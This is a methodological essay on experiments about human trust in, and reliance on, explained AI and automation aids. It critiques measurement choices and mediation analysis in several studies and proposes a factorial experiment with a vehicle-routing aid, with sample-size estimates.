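Two experiments can appear to disagree about trust because they measured different things. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence). Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of software, and reported that explanations increased trust, which they measured as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the software. Cheng and others showed people how an algorithm decided university admissions, and reported that explanations did not affect trust, which they measured with a questionnaire. Both results could be right if explanation increases reliance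 without changing attitudes.

Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring both trust and reliance and using a separate term for each. Some recent papers still present one as the other. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of what would have changed the AI's answer, and used reliance to measure "demonstrated trust" because people can misread questionnaires or answer them with bias. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used a trust questionnaire but interpreted the scores as "subjective reliance". These scores had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's advice, so the two measures shared only about 18 per cent of their variance and neither is a good substitute for the other.

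Rosenthal and Carter used a less direct substitute. Participants played the computer game Snake while they supervised the robot. The researchers reasoned that people who trusted the robot would watch it less and play more. They therefore counted key presses and lost games, and treated better play as a sign of both trust and reliance.

Participants who heard the explanation tended to press more keys and lose fewer games on the first two maps, but not on the third. The explanation had no overall effect on their trust ratings. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that the game detected subtle changes in trust that the questionnaire did not.

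The game may instead have measured how participants managed their attention. Those who heard the explanation reported errors as quickly as the others, so they may just have learned to divide their attention more efficiently. The questionnaire was sensitive enough to detect some changes. The paper's results show that ratings of trust, reliability and dependability all fell clearly when the robot made errors, although its introduction states that the ratings did not change. Key presses also slowed, but participants had to press a separate button to report each error, which could account for some of the slowing.

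The effect of the explanation is also uncertain. It differed significantly between maps, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any single map. All participants saw the maps in the same order, so the explanation may have stopped mattering as they gained experience, or it may have mattered less on the third map because of the map itself.

Eye tracking raises the same difficulty. Patton's review linked less looking to more trust, but researchers in one of the experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues treated longer looks as evidence of workload. An explanation also gives people more to read. Suppose an operator looks at the aid's panel for 6 seconds per mission without explanations and 14 seconds with them. She may trust the aid less or be working harder, but reading a 32-word explanation at 240 words a minute would account for all 8 extra seconds. Looks at the map would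 be a better sign that she was checking the aid, although careful operators also check automation they trust.

### Two ratings from the same person

Ratings of trust and reliance can correlate just because the same person gave both. Some people tend to choose high numbers on any scale. If this tendency accounts for half the variance in each rating, the two will correlate at 0.5 even if trust and reliance are otherwise unrelated.

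Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had students supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. Students could take over if they expected it to fail, and the robot sometimes asked them for help. After each shelf, they rated how much they had trusted the automation and how much they had relied on it, both on an 11-point scale. The researchers fitted a line to the median answers:

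rated reliance = 0.63 × rated trust + 3.27

By this formula, a student who rated trust at 5 would rate reliance at about 6.4, and one who rated trust at 10 would rate reliance at about 9.6. The students answered two similar questions one after the other, so this pattern may not show that people who trust more also rely more. Using medians also hides how much reliance ratings differed among students with the same trust rating.

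The students took over from the robot so rarely that their behaviour can hardly have differed as much as their ratings of reliance did. They took over on 0.6 per cent of its attempts to collect easy objects and 18 per cent of its attempts to collect hard ones. At those rates, the average student would have taken over on about 4 of the robot's 57 or so attempts. A student who rated reliance at 6 may have behaved almost exactly like one who rated it at 9.

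The same problem affects research on understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants rated both their understanding of an AI system and their trust in it. Both ratings rose when a language model explained the system's decisions, and a mediation analysis suggested that better understanding had raised trust. But participants who simply liked the explanations might have rated both higher. Asking participants to predict the system's next decision would have tested their understanding without relying on their own assessment of it.

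### Effects that run in both directions

Trust, reliance and communication also affect one another as people work. Suppose an explanation persuades the operator to accept a bad recommendation, and the vehicle arrives late. She trusts the aid less, rejects its next recommendation and starts asking more questions. A questionnaire at the end would suggest that the explanation had reduced her trust, although the explanation had raised it at first. Her choices also affect what she learns, because she may never find out how a plan she rejected would have turned out.

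Mangalindan and colleagues modelled such changes from one attempt to the next. They assumed that a student's trust was either high or low, and inferred which from when the student took over. They estimated that students left the robot alone on 94 per cent of its attempts at hard objects when trust was high, and on 43 per cent when it was low. However, they had inferred trust from the students' interventions, so this difference is not independent evidence that trust affects intervention. Their estimates of trust did generally rise with the students' trust ratings.

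The model also counted every intervention as a bad experience with the robot, so it recorded the same kind of experience for a student who took over needlessly, and so never saw the robot succeed, as for one who watched it fail.

The robot's requests for help further complicate the results because they affected behaviour directly. Once the robot had handed over the task, a student could not choose whether to leave it alone. In the model, a request for help with a hard object had an estimated probability of 0.13 (uncertainty 0.17) of changing low trust to high, so requests may have had no effect on trust.

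Asking about trust just before each decision makes the order of events clearer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors make diagnoses, with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the participant did on the next problem. When participants initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer more often at higher levels of trust, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95.

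These correlations are much higher than Patton's average of 0.15 across people, partly because they use average behaviour at each level of trust. If people switch in 30, 40 and 50 per cent of problems when they rate their trust at 4, 6 and 8, the three averages lie on a straight line and correlate perfectly with the trust ratings. But the correlation across individual decisions is only about 0.17 if each rating is equally common.

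Even if an experiment measures trust before reliance, a common cause could still affect both. For example, someone who has just seen the AI make three mistakes has reason both to rate their trust in it lower and to check its next answer.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested explanations that appeared only when a participant's trust was below 5. When trust was that low, participants who saw explanations rejected correct advice less often than those who never saw them. But explanations can change trust, so after a few problems the participants with low trust in one group may no longer be comparable with those in the other. Comparing the groups on all disagreements avoids this problem. Results were also better with explanations in that comparison, but the researchers did not test whether the differences were significant.

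### Two models with the same averages

Even an experiment with perfect measures can leave the role of trust unclear. Suppose explanation raises operators' average trust from 4 to 5 out of 7, and their acceptance of recommendations from 60 to 70 per cent. Two models could account for this:

- In model A, explanation raises trust, and each extra point of trust leads operators to accept 10 more recommendations in every 100.
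- In model B, explanation raises trust and acceptance separately, and trust has no effect on acceptance.

Both models predict exactly the same averages, so adding participants would not help to choose between them.

Researchers use mediation analysis to try to choose between the models by comparing operators who gave the same trust rating. Among these operators, those who received explanations should accept more than the others if model B is right, but not if model A is right.

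This works only if nothing else affects both trust and acceptance. Suppose model B is right, but half the operators are unsure of their own skill. These operators trust the aid more and also accept more of its recommendations:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confident operators | Trust 3.5, accept 55% | Trust 4.5, accept 65% |
| Unsure operators | Trust 4.5, accept 65% | Trust 5.5, accept 75% |
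| Average | Trust 4, accept 60% | Trust 5, accept 70% |

Explanation increased acceptance by 10 points in both unsure and confident operators, and trust played no part in the increase. To an experimenter who did not measure self-confidence, trust would seem to account for the whole effect, as in model A, because operators whose trust was 4.5 accepted 65 per cent with or without explanations. But at that level of trust, the operators without explanations were unsure and those with explanations were confident, and this difference in self-confidence hid the effect of explanation.

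As in the mediation studies of reliability, experimenters did not assign trust at random, which *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) identifies as a general problem in social science. Measuring self-confidence would help, but another unmeasured cause might remain. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, notes that researchers cannot test the assumption that there is none and can only calculate how strong such a cause would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

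A correlation between trust and reliance is therefore not enough to show that an explanation affects reliance by changing trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm and how personal an AI's replies were. Participants who thought the AI more competent relied on it more, but there was no evidence that the replies affected reliance by changing trust.

### Raising trust without an explanation

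One way to choose between the models is to run a second experiment that changes trust itself. *Statistically equivalent models with different causal structures* (2023) recommends this for testing mediation in general. For example, a randomly chosen half of the operators could hear a colleague praise the aid before they start. If this raises their trust from 4 to 5, model A predicts that they will accept 70 per cent of recommendations without any explanation, and model B predicts 60 per cent. Random assignment should put about as many unsure operators in each group, so self-confidence no longer confounds the result.

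*Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) describes a way to do this within one experiment. Researchers randomly decide who receives the treatment, and also whether to raise the intermediate variable, lower it or leave it alone. In a study of attitudes to immigration, they might use autobiographical writing tasks to make some people more anxious. For the vehicle aid, they could combine explanation or no explanation with praise, criticism or no comment from a colleague, giving six groups.

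This design assumes that the colleague's comments change acceptance only by changing trust. Besides raising trust, praise might make an operator feel that rejecting the aid would annoy her colleague. The design also assumes that praise and explanation produce the same kind of trust. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) warns that combining experiments is difficult if the intermediate variable effectively differs between them. In Lee and See's terms, praise might raise trust in the aid's performance, whereas an explanation raises trust in its process. Trust in the aid's process might then affect acceptance even if praise did not.

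The design also needs more participants when the comments change trust only slightly. If praise raises trust by only half a point, model A predicts 5 extra acceptances per 100 instead of 10, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants. The result also applies only to people whose trust the comments can change. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) cautions that some difficulties of testing mediation remain even in experiments.

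### Separating reasons from reliability and facts

Testing each kind of explanation with both a good and a poor aid shows whether the explanation widens the difference in trust between them, as it should if it improves calibration, or just raises trust in both. *Working with Industrial Cobots* varied reliability and transparency in an online study in which 124 people watched videos of factory robots. Greater transparency made the robots seem safer and more intelligent, but that result alone could reflect either reassurance or better understanding.

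This design depends on participants having time to learn how reliable their aid is. It also requires a large sample. With four equal groups, detecting a difference in the effect of explanation between the two aids takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size.

To find out what reasons add, experimenters can give everyone the same facts. In the thunderstorm mission, one group could read this:

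"Weight on time: 80 per cent. Storm delay for aircraft: 14 minutes. Aircraft: 34 minutes. Ground vehicle: 26 minutes."

The other group could read this:

"The ground vehicle is better because time has 80 per cent of the weight. The ground vehicle takes 26 minutes, while the aircraft takes 34, including a 14-minute storm delay."

The list works rather like a placebo. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes how drug trials use placebos to separate a drug's chemical effect from the effect of patients' expectations. This can fail if side effects reveal who received the real drug. The vehicle experiment would fail for a different reason if operators explained the list to themselves, as Mueller and colleagues warn. Experimenters could check for this by asking both groups why the aid had chosen the ground vehicle. Adding a third group that saw only the recommendation would show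 how much the facts alone helped, but would make the experiment 50% larger.

### Opening and closing the supervisor's channel

Communication is easier to control than trust because experimenters can switch it on and off. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) recommends varying the treatment and the intermediate variable together when researchers can set both directly. For the vehicle aid, they could give explanations to one group of operators and not to another, and let only some operators in each group report facts to the aid. If explanations help only when operators can report facts, the benefit probably depends on what operators tell the aid.

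Preventing operators from sending reports to the aid might also change their trust, since they may dislike an aid that doesn't use their input. Experimenters could instead keep the buttons for both groups but program the aid to disregard one group's reports, so that both spend the same time sending messages. This would be dangerous in real operations, and it works best in short experiments because operators would soon notice if the aid kept choosing a road they had reported closed.

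### Repeated measurements and enough errors

Measuring each operator several times shows whether trust changes before reliance or after it. It also lets experimenters compare each operator with herself, which removes stable differences between people, such as a general readiness to trust technology. According to Raees and Papangelis, most studies of appropriate reliance use fixed measures for each interaction, and few examine how reliance develops.

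Giving the same person both explained and unexplained recommendations requires fewer participants, but assumes that one condition does not affect the next, which Imai calls the assumption of no carryover. Explanations can easily violate this assumption, because an operator who learns from them that the aid underestimates storms will remember this after the explanations stop. Srinivasan and Thomason used separate groups for this reason.

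Asking about trust repeatedly also takes time and may change behaviour. If each rating takes 10 seconds, rating trust after each of 120 missions would take 20 minutes, while rating it after every tenth mission would take 2. Experimenters could have some participants give no ratings, to see whether giving ratings makes people more cautious.

Experiments also need enough errors by the automation to measure how well people catch them. Rosenthal and Carter's participants each saw the robot make just two errors. Suppose operators reject 65 per cent of wrong recommendations on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point improvement, experimenters would need roughly this many participants:

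| Wrong recommendations per person | Participants per group |
|---|---|
| 2 | 218 |
| 12 | 66 |
| 24 | 51 |

Increasing the number of aid errors each participant sees from 2 to 12 reduces the number of participants needed far more than increasing it from 12 to 24. But an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only 12 errors in 240 missions, so studying the errors of such a reliable aid requires long sessions or many participants. A less reliable aid would allow shorter sessions or fewer participants, but operators might check it more than they would check a real system.

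Finally, experimenters should decide on their analysis before they see the results. Rosenthal and Carter used three measures of game play and 11 questionnaire items about trust or errors. If explanation affected none of these 14 measures, and the measures were independent, there would still be a 51 per cent chance that at least one showed a significant difference. The chance would be different if the measures were related, but the risk would remain. Experimenters can reduce it by specifying beforehand one main measure for each outcome, the comparisons they will make and the participants they will exclude. They can still explore the rest of the data, but should treat anything they find as an idea for another experiment.

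### An experiment with the vehicle aid

One experiment could combine most of these designs. Each operator would complete 120 missions with an aid that is right on 96 of them. On 12 missions, the aid would choose the wrong plan because it allowed too little time for a storm. The operator could detect this by comparing the delay stated in its message with her map. On the other 12, the aid would plan to use a road even though she had just heard on the radio that it was closed, and nothing in the aid's message would reveal the mistake.

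The experimenters would randomly vary three things, which gives eight groups:

- The aid lists facts, or gives the same facts with a reason.
- The instructions describe the aid as right on four missions in five, or as wrong on one mission in five.
- The aid replans when the operator reports a fact, or cannot receive reports.

The two descriptions of the aid's reliability contain the same information, but the favourable one should produce more trust. The experimenters would have to confirm this in a pilot test, since the wording may have little effect. Operators would rate their trust after every tenth mission. They would accept or reject each plan before they could send a report, so that the aid's response to a report could not change that mission's reliance score.

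Each account of how reasons work predicts a different pattern:

| Reasons work by | Effect of adding reasons | Effect of favourable wording | Effect of closing the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising general trust | Higher trust, and more right and wrong plans accepted | The same | Reasons still have their effect |
| Giving evidence about the mission | More storm errors rejected, but no change on closed roads | No such improvement | Reasons still have their effect |
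| Improving communication | More useful reports and earlier arrivals | No such improvement | Arrivals are no longer earlier |
| Changing ratings alone | Higher trust ratings, but the same choices and reports | Higher trust ratings, but the same choices and reports | Ratings still rise |

More than one account could be right. For example, reasons might help operators catch storm errors and also prompt them to report closed roads. If reasons raised trust and acceptance, but favourable wording raised trust just as much without changing acceptance, that would favour model B over model A.

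On the assumptions used for the error table, about 132 people would be enough to detect a 10-point average effect of reasons on the rejection of storm errors. Detecting a 10-point difference in that effect between channels would take about 530 people, or 66 in each group, and few organisations could spare that many trained operators. Giving everyone the same instructions and varying only the reasons and the channel would halve the number of groups, but detecting the same difference would still take about 530 people because precision depends on the total number. Researchers with only a few dozen professionals would do better to test one question, such as whether reasons help the professionals reject storm errors, and to leave the role of trust to a larger study with novices.
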